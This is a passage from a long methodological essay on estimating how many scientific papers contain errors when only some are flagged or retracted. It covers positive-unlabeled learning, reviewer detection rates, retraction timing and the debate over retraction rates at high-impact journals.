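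Even without such a region, SCAR limits the share of unflagged papers that can have errors. Suppose that small single-centre trials make up 10% of flagged papers and 4% of unflagged ones. Under SCAR, unflagged papers with errors have the same mix of study types as flagged papers, so 10% of them are small single-centre trials. If more than 40% of unflagged papers had errors, small single-centre trials with errors would make up more than 4% of unflagged papers, but all small single-centre trials together make up only 4%. So at most 40% of unflagged papers have errors, and the share reaches 40% only if every small single-centre trial among them has an error.

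Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, automate this kind of argument by fitting smooth curves to a classifier's scores. In one simulation, they estimated a share of 10.7% when the true share was 10%. Bekker and colleagues point out that such methods settle the ambiguity by attributing as many missing labels as possible to poor detection. If no region contains only papers with errors, these methods tend to overestimate the number of errors.

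In some groups of papers, nearly all are bad. In the two studies of proven misconduct mentioned earlier, journals had published notices for around 80% of the papers. Under SCAR, *c* would then be that high across the whole literature, which is not credible because the detection probability for invented references was probably no higher than about 0.1%. We know those papers are bad because an institution investigated them, and the investigation also made the journals far more likely to act. This problem will be common because the papers we know to be bad are usually ones that somebody has already examined.

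Researchers can also estimate detection probabilities by planting errors and counting how many the checkers find. Even a rough figure is useful. If people flag at least a tenth of the papers with errors, the base error rate is at most ten times the flagged share. But the planted errors and the checking in the experiment have to resemble the real ones.

The most direct way to separate the error rate from the detection probability is an audit that applies the same thorough check to 500 randomly chosen papers from each group. If the check misses nothing, it should find about five errors in the group A sample and about 50 in the group B sample, a difference that no amount of correction data could reveal. Dividing each group's flagged share by its audited error rate also gives the detection probability, which is 10% in group A and 1% in group B.

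A researcher also needs the true flagged share for this, and common ways of assembling data don't preserve it. If she downloads every retraction and adds an equal number of unretracted papers for comparison, half of her dataset is flagged only because she built it that way. Some algorithms also assume that the unlabeled set is a sample of the whole population, but in correction records the flagged papers have been removed from it. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) addresses the resulting bias by including the labeled cases when computing the loss on unlabeled data. This should make little difference for retractions, which are about 0.2% of papers. It matters more where flags are common, as among papers with complaints on PubPeer, a fifth of which had notices.

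### Counting each flagged paper more than once

If we know the detection probabilities and SAR holds, we can correct the bias from uneven checking by giving each flagged paper a weight of 1/*e*(*x*). A flagged paper with a detection probability of 1% represents 100 papers with errors, 99 of which nobody caught. The sum of the weights estimates the number of papers with errors. In the example, the 100 flagged papers from famous journals count five times each and the 20 from obscure journals count 100 times each, which gives the correct totals of 500 and 2,000.

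This is inverse-propensity weighting. It is right on average because correct papers add nothing to the sum, and a paper with an error has a chance *e*(*x*) of entering it and adds 1/*e*(*x*) when it does, so its expected contribution is 1.

Training a classifier takes one more step, because some unflagged papers contain errors and would otherwise count as correct. Bekker and colleagues enter each flagged paper twice, as a positive with weight 1/*e*(*x*) and as a negative with weight 1 − 1/*e*(*x*), which is below zero. If *e*(*x*) is 0.01 for an obscure journal, a flagged paper from it counts as 100 papers with errors and as minus 99 correct ones. On average, the minus 99 cancels out the 99 similar unflagged papers that have errors but are counted as correct.

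The weights are largest where errors are least likely to be detected, so the estimate there depends on few flags. With 2,000 errors and a 1% chance of detecting each one, the expected number of flags is 20, but luck could easily produce 15 or 25, which would move the estimate to 1,500 or 2,500. A wrong detection probability is a bigger problem because collecting more data won't correct it. With 20 flags, assuming 0.5% instead of 1% would double the estimate to 4,000 errors. *PUe* (2026), a method that uses normalised versions of these weights, includes the same caution that the bias can become large when a wrong detection probability is close to zero.

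The method fails when the detection probability *e*(*x*) is zero. A field in which nobody checks papers has no flagged papers to weight, so it adds nothing to the estimate however many errors it contains. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that *e*(*x*) is above zero for almost all positives.

### Learning the detection probabilities from the same records

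Researchers usually don't know the detection probability *e*(*x*) and have tried to estimate it from the flags themselves. Bekker and colleagues explain that this requires a further assumption, because if any paper can have any detection probability, a missing flag could always mean either that the paper is probably correct or that nobody would have caught an error in it. They therefore assume that detection depends on fewer features than errors do.

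Suppose detection depends only on the journal, while errors depend on the journal and the sample size. Every error within one journal then has the same chance of being flagged, so SCAR holds there. A SCAR method can estimate that journal's detection probability if one of the extra conditions, such as a region of bad papers, also holds within the journal. With many features, the groups of papers that share the same values become too small for this. In that case, Bekker and colleagues alternate between fitting a model of errors and a model of detection. In each round, they use the current versions of both models to compute the chance that an unflagged paper has an error, with the same formula as in the first section, and refit the models to the result. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) instead fits the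 two models together by minimising a single measure of how poorly they fit the data. On 20 datasets, this method did as well as or better than the leading alternatives.

It is hard to name a feature of papers that affects errors but not detection. Shared data, for example, let outsiders find mistakes, and authors who know that outsiders will look may also make fewer. Sample size might affect how closely people read a trial. A model that is wrong about which features affect errors and which affect detection can still fit the flags well, because the flags only constrain the product of two probabilities, that a paper has an error and that the error is detected.

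In newer work, *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* makes a new assumption about how positives get their labels. Kumagai and colleagues object that existing SAR methods either lack theoretical guarantees or need restrictive assumptions and break down when these fail. Their proposed method instead requires a confidence score for each labeled positive, which is the probability that a case with its features is positive. Dividing the predicted chance of a label by this score gives *e*(*x*), by the equation at the start of this section.

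For a flagged paper, such a score would have to estimate the share of papers with the same features that are wrong, even if the expert is certain that this one is. Kumagai and colleagues show that the scores needn't be accurate probabilities if the aim is only to rank cases. They can all be too high and still lead to the best ranking, as long as they put the cases in the right order. But a ranking doesn't give a base error rate, and experts who had seen only the flagged papers would be guessing at the order too.

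### When detection depends on the error itself

Some errors are simply harder to find than others, and the difference may not show in any recorded feature. Bekker and colleagues have a third category for labeling that depends on more than the features, "selected not at random". (Kumar and Lambert use the same name more broadly, for any detection probability that isn't constant.)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 papers with identical features, 100 have a gross error, such as impossible percentages, which readers catch half the time. Another 900 have a subtle error, which readers catch 1% of the time. On average, readers would flag 50 gross errors and nine subtle ones. Gross errors are 10% of the errors but 85% of the flagged ones, so anyone who used the flags to learn what errors look like would learn mostly about gross errors.

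The base error rate can be estimated even when labeling depends on unobserved variables, if the average detection probability is known. Teisseyre and colleagues write that modeling is impossible in this case unless those variables become available, which is too strong for the base rate alone. In the example, the average detection probability is 59 in 1,000, and dividing the 59 flags by it gives the correct total of 1,000 papers with errors. But that average is hard to find. An experimenter who planted only gross errors would measure a detection probability of 50% and conclude that only 118 papers had errors.

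If the subtlety shows in the features, SAR can account for it. Bekker and Davis describe one such assumption, called the probabilistic gap, under which positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labeled. For example, a disease with few symptoms is harder to diagnose. Ranking papers by their chance of a flag then still works, because both factors in the product rise together. In the example with famous and obscure journals, the factors move in opposite directions, so the assumption does not hold and cannot justify the ranking.

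One can also split the errors by kind. Kumar and Lambert sort the labeled positives into clusters, estimate the number of unlabeled positives for each cluster, and add up the results. With flagged papers, the clusters might be duplicated images, copied text and wrong sums. But the method assumes that every unlabeled positive resembles some labeled one, and they warn that it may underestimate the total if some don't. Bugs in code that no outsider has seen would have few or no flagged counterparts, so the estimate would mostly miss them. Limiting the estimate from the start to one narrow kind of error, such as references to works that don't exist, avoids much of this problem, because such errors are more nearly equal in how hard they are to find.

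### Allowing for false flags

So far a correct paper could never get a flag. If it can, with probability *f*(*x*), the equation has a second term:

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*) + *f*(*x*) × P(*y* = 0 | *x*)

There are now three unknowns, and even a small *f*(*x*) can greatly distort the estimate because correct papers may far outnumber those with errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 papers have an error and the detection probability is 5%, which gives five true flags. If one in 2,000 of the correct papers also gets a flag, that adds about five false ones. Someone who knew the detection probability but ignored false flags would divide the ten flags by 5% and estimate that 200 papers have errors, twice the true number.

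In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) show that correcting a classifier's measured performance requires both the base rate and the share of labeled cases that really are positive. To estimate only the number of wrong papers, the share of true flags is enough if the detection probability is known. Half of the ten flags are genuine, so with a detection probability of 5%, the estimate is 5 / 0.05 = 100 wrong papers. The share of true flags is the easiest of the unknowns to measure, because there are few flagged papers and experts can review a sample of them. A retraction over an authorship dispute would count as a false flag in a study of wrong results, even if the journal was right to retract the paper.

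### Verification bias and selective labels

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes (1983) studied a version of this problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test comes out positive for 60 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then biopsy all 150 patients who tested positive but only 85 of the 850 who tested negative. They should find 60 ill patients in the first group and four in the second. Among the biopsied patients, the test appears to have caught 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, but it actually caught only 60% of all cases.

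Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that the decision to do a biopsy depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. The four cases among 85 biopsies then imply 40 cases among all 850 patients with a negative test, which gives the test's true recall of 60 in 100. This works because the hospital records who had a biopsy and keeps the results of those who turned out to be healthy. Correction records don't show which papers were checked, and they leave out checks that found no error. If 50 people check a paper's calculations and find nothing wrong, its correction record looks the same as that of a paper nobody opened.

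Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called a related problem in evaluating bail decisions "selective labels". A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges also notice things in the courtroom that aren't recorded, so released and jailed defendants with the same file may differ. To get around this, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. If judges receive similar cases, the defendants a lenient judge releases show how some of the defendants a stricter judge jails would have behaved if released.

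The equivalent for research would be similar papers going to more and less demanding checkers. Journals don't assign papers that way, but a journal sometimes changes how strictly it checks them, as Anaesthesia did when it began routinely asking for patient spreadsheets. Comparing submissions from before and after such a change can then serve the same purpose as comparing judges, if the submissions themselves didn't change much.

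## Measuring how much checking a paper has received

If the flags alone can't reveal the detection probability, we can try to build it up from how many people checked a paper and how good they were at it. If *n* people check a paper independently, and each has a chance *q* of catching a particular error and getting it recorded, the earlier formula for many users gives the detection probability:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

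If each checker has a 30% chance (*q*) of catching the error, at least one of five checkers will catch it 83% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes nine checkers when *q* is 30%, 59 when it is 5%, and 299 when it is 1%.

Extra checkers don't help with an error that the published material doesn't reveal, because *q* is then zero. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on misreported statistics, points out that peer reviewers seldom have the data or the code, so they can't check the most important parts of an analysis, and that they wouldn't realistically have time to anyway.

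### When checkers miss the same errors

The formula assumes that one checker's miss tells us nothing about the next checker's chances. That is false if some errors are hard for everybody. In each row of this invented example, a checker catches 30% of errors on average, but the rows differ in how evenly the difficulty is spread:

| Chance of catching an error | 1 checker | 2 checkers | 5 checkers | 20 checkers |
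|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every error | 30% | 51% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 55% for half of them, 5% for the rest | 30% | 45% | 60% | 82% |
| 60% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 30% | 42% | 49% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the first five checkers find nearly all the errors that anyone will ever find, and another fifteen find almost no more. Using the average *q* in the formula overstates *d* whenever two or more people check and some errors are harder to find than others.

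Differences in skill among checkers do less harm. If the people who check a paper are drawn at random from a mixed pool, the formula still works with the pool's average *q*. But five people who run the same software on a paper will miss the same errors, and should count as roughly one checker.

### How often one reviewer catches an error

Researchers have measured *q* by planting errors in manuscripts. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses, which puts *q* at about 25%. Whether reviewers knew who wrote the paper or had to sign their reports made no significant difference. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, describes what appears to be the same experiment in Times Higher Education's *The peer review drugs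 don’t work*. He says no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors and a fifth found none, although he puts the number of reviewers at 300.

A larger trial by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gave similar results. It tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%, and training them made little difference. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given major error, two reviewers working independently would both miss it about half the time.

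Two real reviewers probably do worse than that, because they tend to notice the same things. The error that reviewers caught most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it. If half of all reviewers spotted it in the first paper, they caught the other eight errors about 26% of the time on average. A third reviewer is therefore more likely to report the biased randomisation again than to report any particular one of the other errors.

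Reviewers also varied widely in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58. If all reviewers had been equally good and had caught each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been more skilled, tried harder or written down more of what they saw.

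In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls reviewing the paper with eight errors without knowing that it was an experiment. She wrote down only part of what she noticed, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She thinks many reviewers would have done the same, so the number of errors they reported may understate how many they saw. Smith replied that most reviewers still miss most errors. The larger trial gives him some support. If reviewers mainly stopped early because they had already found enough to reject the paper, those who didn't recommend rejection should have reported more errors than those who did, but they reported fewer.

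Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in randomised trials. So 20% to 33% seems a reasonable range for the detection rate of medical reviewers when the faults are visible in the manuscript. Researchers test AI checkers with planted errors too, but a rate measured for one kind of checker can't be assumed to hold for another. Using 30% would be especially wrong for people who open a paper only to find something to cite.

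### Who counts as a checker

Estimating *n* is harder because no one keeps a log of who has checked a paper. Researchers instead use numbers that are easy to collect, but most of these don't measure checking.

Citations are the most common measure of how much checking a paper has received. A citation shows that an author listed the paper as a reference, but that author may have repeated the analysis, read only the abstract or copied the reference from another paper. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) mentions a study of 25 retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben. Of the citations these papers received after retraction, 74% did not clearly indicate that the work had been retracted. Authors who overlook a retraction notice have probably not examined the data.

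Citation counts also depend on whether people believe the paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) notes that scientists are good at predicting which findings will replicate, so bad papers may get fewer citations. A paper with few citations may have gone unread, or several experts may have read it closely and decided to avoid it.

Download counts are an even weaker measure of checking. They include requests from automated programs and from people who never open the file, and they exclude anyone who got a copy from a colleague.

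The usual measure of online attention is a score from the company Altmetric, which combines mentions in news outlets and on social media. Serghiou and colleagues compared retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journal issues and found that the retracted papers tended to have higher scores. After they adjusted for attention that came after the retraction, this was still true in 23 of 31 matched groups. Attention may expose errors, or surprising false results may attract both readers and critics. They also read the tweets posted before retraction about eight papers that were already popular by then. These papers had a median of 17 such tweets each, and none of the tweets was negative, so they don't look like checking.

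Memon and colleagues studied how much attention retractions receive. Among 3,271 retracted papers, every 100 additional citations before retraction were associated with about 20 more online mentions in the twelve months around the retraction. Highly cited papers also lost more citations after retraction than similar unretracted papers did. Memon and colleagues favour the explanation that news of a retraction matters mainly to people who already know the finding, so it spreads further when many people know it.

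These data can't show that errors in highly cited papers are more likely to be caught, because they include only papers whose errors were caught. Suppose that 100 highly cited papers and 100 obscure ones contain errors. Journals might retract 50 of the highly cited papers and five of the obscure ones, or five of each. In both cases, the retractions of highly cited papers could draw the same extra attention. To measure detection, researchers would need a set of papers known to contain errors, including those that journals never retracted. They could then compare the shares of highly cited and obscure papers that had been flagged.

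PubPeer comments are a closer measure of checking, since someone has usually looked at a figure or a number before complaining about it. But people rarely post to report that they checked a paper and found nothing wrong. In the sample that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós sorted, 83% of the papers with comments had alleged errors or misconduct. A researcher who uses comments to measure scrutiny is therefore mostly counting reported problems, which are what the amount of scrutiny was supposed to help explain.

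Shared data and code affect *q* more than *n*. They let readers catch errors that can't be seen in the text, as the spreadsheets did for Carlisle, but the fact that a file is public doesn't show that anyone has opened it.

A reanalysis checks a paper by running its original data through the same analysis or a different one. It can catch a coding mistake or a result that depends on one arbitrary choice. It can easily miss invented data, because a competent forger's dataset reproduces the published table.

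Replication attempts collect new data, so they test a paper's claim more than the paper itself. A false claim can survive a replication that repeats the original design flaw. A successful replication can also miss an error in the original paper, as when the authors invented their data but happened to be right about the effect. A replication may fail because of chance or different conditions. Published replications are also a selective record. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* notes that negative studies that overturn positive findings often go unpublished, and that nobody has had time to replicate recent papers.

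If a journal did keep a log of checks, including those that found nothing, it could use a version of the formula in which each checker has a different chance of success:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ)

Two peer reviewers might each have a 2% chance of catching a particular coding bug, and someone who reruns the shared code might have a 60% chance. Together they would catch it about 62% of the time. Five hundred authors who cite the paper without looking at the code would not raise that figure, because each has no chance of catching the bug.

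### Time at risk

A paper published last month has had little time to be flagged, even if many people will eventually check it. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) collected 2,047 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, in May 2012. The papers were retracted an average of 32.91 months after publication, with a standard deviation of 34.24 months. The spread is large because a few retractions come very late. Steen and colleagues estimated that about half come within 20 months, but the slowest took 304 months.

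If a two-year-old paper hasn't been retracted, we know only that any retraction will take more than two years. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such papers out makes recent retractions look faster than they are. In Steen and colleagues' data, papers published up to 2002 took an average of 49.82 months to be retracted, and later ones took 23.82. But a paper from 2010 could be in the sample only if its journal retracted it within about two years, so the slow cases from that year are missing. When Steen and colleagues sorted the same papers by year of retraction, the average rose slightly, from 29.60 months before 2003 to 33.81 afterwards. They think journals did get faster, but acknowledge that later retractions could weaken this conclusion.

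A survival model handles the problem by including unflagged papers but counting each only for the time it has been exposed. A two-year-old paper contributes to the estimated chance of a flag for months 1 to 24 but not for month 25.

Survival models come from the study of deaths, which everyone eventually has. Most papers never get a flag, so a better choice is a "cure model", which doctors use when some patients will never relapse. It adds a group for whom the event never happens:

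P(no flag by age *t*) = 1 − π*F*(*t*)

Here π is the share of papers that will ever be flagged, and *F*(*t*) is the share of those flagged by age *t*. If there are no false flags, π equals *p* times the eventual detection probability. The papers that are never flagged therefore include all the correct ones and every wrong one whose error never surfaces, such as a paper with a bug in code that has since been deleted. More years of data would improve the estimate of π but wouldn't separate the correct papers from the wrong ones in this group.

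How much a paper's age should reassure us depends on how likely an error is to be detected eventually. Steen and colleagues estimate that 35.2% of eventual retractions happen within a year and 82.6% within five. Suppose that 20% of papers have an error and that journals eventually retract 90% of those. An unretracted paper then has a 14.6% chance of an error after one year, 6.0% after five and 2.4% once all the retractions have happened. If journals eventually retract only 5% of the papers with errors, waiting hardly lowers the chance, which is 19.7% after one year and 19.2% once all the retractions have happened.

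Steen and colleagues used their curve to predict how many papers published in 2010 would eventually be retracted. Journals had already retracted 151, and the curve puts 68.41% of retractions within three years of publication, so they estimated a total of 151 / 0.6841 = 221. This is probably too low, because the papers had been out for less than two and a half years, and about 22 months on average, when the data were collected. A share nearer 50% would fit that better and would give a total closer to 300. The curve also assumes that journals retract every paper that deserves it within 200 months, so the estimate leaves out papers with errors that journals will never act on.

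Some problems also take longer than others to lead to a retraction. Retractions for misconduct took 46.78 months on average and retractions for error 26.03, so two years without a retraction are weaker evidence against fraud than against an honest mistake. Corrections come sooner. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) found average delays of 233 days at Nature, 136 at Science and 232 at PNAS, although many of those corrections fixed things like figures and authors' names.

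A paper's age can also be longer than the time in which its faults could easily have been found. Journals had retracted about 200 papers for plagiarism by May 2012, only 41 of them before 2007. A 1985 paper with copied text had been in print for decades before editors could easily search for the source, so the lack of a retraction during most of that time is weak evidence that the paper was original.

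### Audits that find nothing

An audit removes much of this guesswork, because the auditors know which papers they checked and what they looked for. Suppose they check *n* randomly chosen papers and find no errors. If the base error rate is *p* and they never miss an error, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. We can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". The bound is 3% for 100 papers and 1% for 300. If the auditors find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

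The 95% refers to the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean audit would happen less than 5% of the time.

If the auditors catch only a share *r* of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). If they catch 30%, as a typical BMJ reviewer does, 300 clean audits give a bound of 3.3% instead of 1%. If we treat the absence of a retraction as a clean audit and journals retract 1% of the papers that deserve it, 300 unretracted papers give a bound of 100%, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

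Auditors can keep *r* high by looking for problems they can confirm or rule out from documents, such as outcome switching, where a trial reports different outcomes from those specified in its protocol. *Randomly auditing research labs* describes the COMPARE project, which compared 67 trials in the top five medical journals with their protocols and found outcome switching in 58 of them. If it had found none, the rule would have put the rate of outcome switching below about 4.5%.

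The philosopher Deborah Mayo counts a clean result as evidence for a claim when the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed a problem had the claim been false. Suppose auditors check 300 papers and find no errors. If they catch every error, the audits are a severe test of the claim that at most 1% of papers have an error, because a higher rate would have produced at least one discovery about 95% of the time or more. If their recall is only 1%, the audits are hardly a test, because the auditors would find nothing 94% of the time even if 2% of papers had errors.

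For a single paper, the severity of a check is the probability that it would detect the kind of error in question if the paper had one. Bayesian critics object that this leaves out the base error rate. If 90% of the papers in some field have an error and a check catches 90% of those, a paper that passes still has a 47% chance of containing one. Mayo answers such objections by saying that severity describes how thoroughly someone has tested this claim, which doesn't depend on how many similar claims are false. That is a good reason to report the check's detection probability separately, but someone deciding whether to rely on the paper also needs to know the chance that it contains an error, which is 47% in this example.

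## Why high-impact journals retract more: errors or scrutiny

Some of the most famous scientific journals retract a larger share of their papers than less famous ones. They may publish more errors, or their errors may be more likely to lead to a retraction. Researchers have argued about this for almost twenty years.

### The retraction index

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year, and scientists often treat it as a measure of prestige. Fang and Casadevall (2011), in *Retracted Science and the Retraction Index*, compared it with how often journals retract. Both men edited microbiology journals, and Fang's had just retracted six papers by a single researcher. As Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011) explains, they counted each journal's retractions from 2001 to 2010 and divided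 by the number of articles with abstracts that it had published:

retraction index = 1,000 × retractions / articles

A journal with 5 retractions and 10,000 articles therefore has an index of 0.5. Fang and Casadevall computed the index for 17 journals with impact factors from 2 to 53.5 and found that journals with higher impact factors tended to have higher indices (p < 0.0001 for a rank correlation). Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013), in *Deep impact*, later fitted a straight line to the same data, which accounted for 77% of the variation in the index between journals (*r*² = 0.77).

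Seventeen journals is a small sample. Most were specialist titles in fields such as microbiology and immunology, and the rest included general journals such as Nature, Science and the New England Journal of Medicine. A few researchers can also change a journal's index considerably. One reader of Retraction Watch pointed out that eight of Science's retractions were of papers by the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön.

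### Results that don't fit

Nagella and Madhugiri (2020), in *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics*, computed the same index for three groups of medical journals, using retractions from 2010 to 2020. They found no significant correlation with impact factor in any of them:

| Group | Journals | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 32 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Neurosurgery | 23 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
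| High-impact clinical journals | 41 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

A moderate correlation is still quite possible, because with so few journals the 95% confidence interval for neurosurgery runs from about −0.1 to 0.65. But an *r*² of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, which isn't compatible with any of the three groups.

Nagella and Madhugiri also found two exceptions. Among the high-impact journals, the index rose with the H-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a journal's papers have at least *h* citations each. In neurosurgery, impact factor predicted the index after they adjusted for the H-index and the number of papers. The neurosurgery result is fragile because twelve of the 23 journals had exactly one retraction, so their indices differ only because some published more papers than others. The H-index result is stronger (p = 0.002) and fits the older finding that widely cited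 journals retract more.

In anaesthesia, a few serial fraudsters largely determine which journals have high retraction rates. The Canadian Journal of Anesthesia had a retraction index of 17.4, and Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt wrote all 39 of the papers it retracted.

In *Retracted publications in medical journals*, Sebo counted 878 retractions up to December 2024 in 131 of the highest-impact journals in nine medical fields. Forty-seven of the journals had none. Anaesthesiology journals had 382, and two authors, Boldt and Hironobu Ueshima, accounted for more than 200.

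Sebo puts the overall retraction rate at 2.1 per 1,000 papers, about four times the 0.5 he found in an earlier study of journals of all ranks. But the earlier study counted only retractions for misconduct. Counting only those retractions here gives 1.3 per 1,000, and leaving out anaesthesiology lowers that to about 0.6, so a high impact factor doesn't guarantee a high retraction rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years, but it suggests that much of the apparent excess comes from one field.

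### Three explanations

Fang and Casadevall's main concern was that prestige encourages bad research. A paper in a top journal can bring a job or a grant, and these journals prefer clean, striking results. Real experiments are messier, so "desperate authors may be enticed to take short cuts".

*High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions* (Jump, 2011) also reports the view that papers in high-impact journals get more scrutiny. More people read these papers and try to build on them, so someone is more likely to notice an error.

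Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, suggested a simpler explanation, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013). He notes that high-impact journals are more likely to have clear misconduct policies, so they may retract more of the bad papers that people report to them.

All three could be true at once, as in this invented example:

| | High-impact journals | Other journals |
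|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers with an error that deserves retraction | 300 | 200 |
| Errors that readers report | 60 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Papers that the journals retract | 30 (50% of those reported) | 5 (25% of those reported) |
| Retraction index | 3 | 0.5 |

The index is six times as high in the first group because errors are 1.5 times as common, readers report them twice as often, and journals act on twice the share of reports. A reader couldn't work out any of these three ratios from the last row alone, for the same reason that they couldn't work out a base error rate from flags alone.

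Other data could help distinguish these explanations. If high-impact journals publish more errors, checking all journals in the same way should find more errors in the high-impact ones. If the difference is due to closer scrutiny by readers, the check should find errors equally often in all journals, but readers should already have reported a larger share of those in high-impact journals. If it is due to the journals' policies, errors and complaints should be equally common in all journals, but high-impact journals should retract more papers per valid complaint.

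Steen and colleagues tried to test the effect of readers' scrutiny by measuring how long journals took to retract papers. They reasoned that if papers in high-impact journals get more scrutiny, their errors should surface sooner. Retractions for misconduct did come slightly sooner in these journals, but impact factor explained only about 1% of the variation in the delay. Across all retractions, impact factor and delay were not significantly related. They concluded that scrutiny was not a major factor.

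That conclusion is too strong. Their data, like Memon and colleagues' data on citations, include only retracted papers, so extra readers could expose many more errors without shortening the average delay. Much of the delay may also come after someone reports the problem, while an institution investigates.

In their data, papers retracted for error came from journals with an average impact factor of 11.0, compared with 9.1 for misconduct and only 2.6 for plagiarism. If high-impact journals were simply more willing to retract papers for any reason, we might expect them to retract more plagiarised papers too. But plagiarists may avoid famous journals, where someone would probably recognise the text, so the low plagiarism figure is weak evidence against Fanelli's explanation.

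### Brembs's argument from citations

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, argues that scrutiny plays at most a small part. He first points out that most retracted papers come from low-ranking journals, so people are willing to pursue errors there and the journals are willing to retract. In an extreme example from Jump, Acta Crystallographica Section E, with an impact factor of 0.41, published 105 retraction notices between 2006 and 2010, all because of one fraud by two researchers. As Brembs concedes, such cases show only that low-ranking journals get some scrutiny. Those journals could still get much less per paper.

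Brembs's main argument compares retractions with citations. If papers in high-ranking journals have more readers, they should be cited more as well as retracted more. Citing a paper is much easier than getting one retracted, so journal rank should predict citations better than retractions. He finds the opposite, with an *r*² of about 0.2 for citations and just under 0.8 for retractions.

However, the two figures use different units of analysis. The retraction figure, 0.77, comes from Fang and Casadevall's data, in which each data point is a journal. The citation figure comes from *The weakening relationship between the Impact Factor and papers' citations*, in which each data point is a single paper. For millions of papers, Lozano, Larivière and Gingras (2012) compared the journal's impact factor with the citations the paper received over two years.

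This matters because papers in the same journal differ widely in how often they are cited. Suppose that four papers in one journal get 0, 0, 2 and 18 citations, and four in another get 0, 0, 1 and 3. The averages are 5 and 1, yet the journal accounts for only 12% of the variation in citations among the eight papers. Averaging removes the variation within journals, which is why *r*² is usually much higher for journal averages than for single papers.

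To compare citations with retractions fairly, we need the same unit for both:

| | Single papers | Whole journals |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | About 0.2 | Very high |
| Retractions | Below 0.001 (invented example) | 0.77 |

A journal's impact factor correlates very strongly with its citations almost by definition, because the impact factor is an average of citations. Brembs, Button and Munafò mention a study of 100 journals that found a very strong correlation even with median citations. For single papers, the *r*² between impact factor and retraction is tiny because retractions are so rare. If half of all papers appeared in journals that retract 2 per 1,000 and half in journals that retract 0.2 per 1,000, *r*² would be about 0.0007, despite the tenfold difference in rates.

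Journal rank therefore probably predicts citations better than retractions on either unit, which is what Brembs says we should expect if readership matters. This removes his main reason for thinking that scrutiny isn't important, but it doesn't show that scrutiny is important.

There is also direct evidence that a journal's prestige attracts attention to a paper regardless of its content. *Should citations be field-normalized in evaluative bibliometrics?* (2019) describes a study by Larivière and Gingras of papers that had appeared in two journals. On average, the copy in the higher-impact journal received twice as many citations as the other. Researchers can cite a paper without checking it, so errors in the higher-impact journal were not necessarily twice as likely to be found, but it would be surprising if the extra attention exposed no extra errors.

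### The same check for every journal

A better way to find out whether high-ranking journals publish more errors is to apply one check to papers from all journals, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Differences in readership then can't affect the result. Brembs collected studies that did this:

| Check | Result for higher-ranking journals | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal structures | Five top journals significantly below average | Accuracy of the published model |
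| Gene names in spreadsheets | More errors | Definite errors, usually in supplementary files |
| Reported p-values | More errors that change significance | Definite errors, some affecting conclusions |
| Statistical power | No relationship, or lower power | Method |
| Randomisation in animal studies | Reported less often | Method, or how fully authors describe it |
| Duplicated images | Fewer | Errors or manipulation in the figures |

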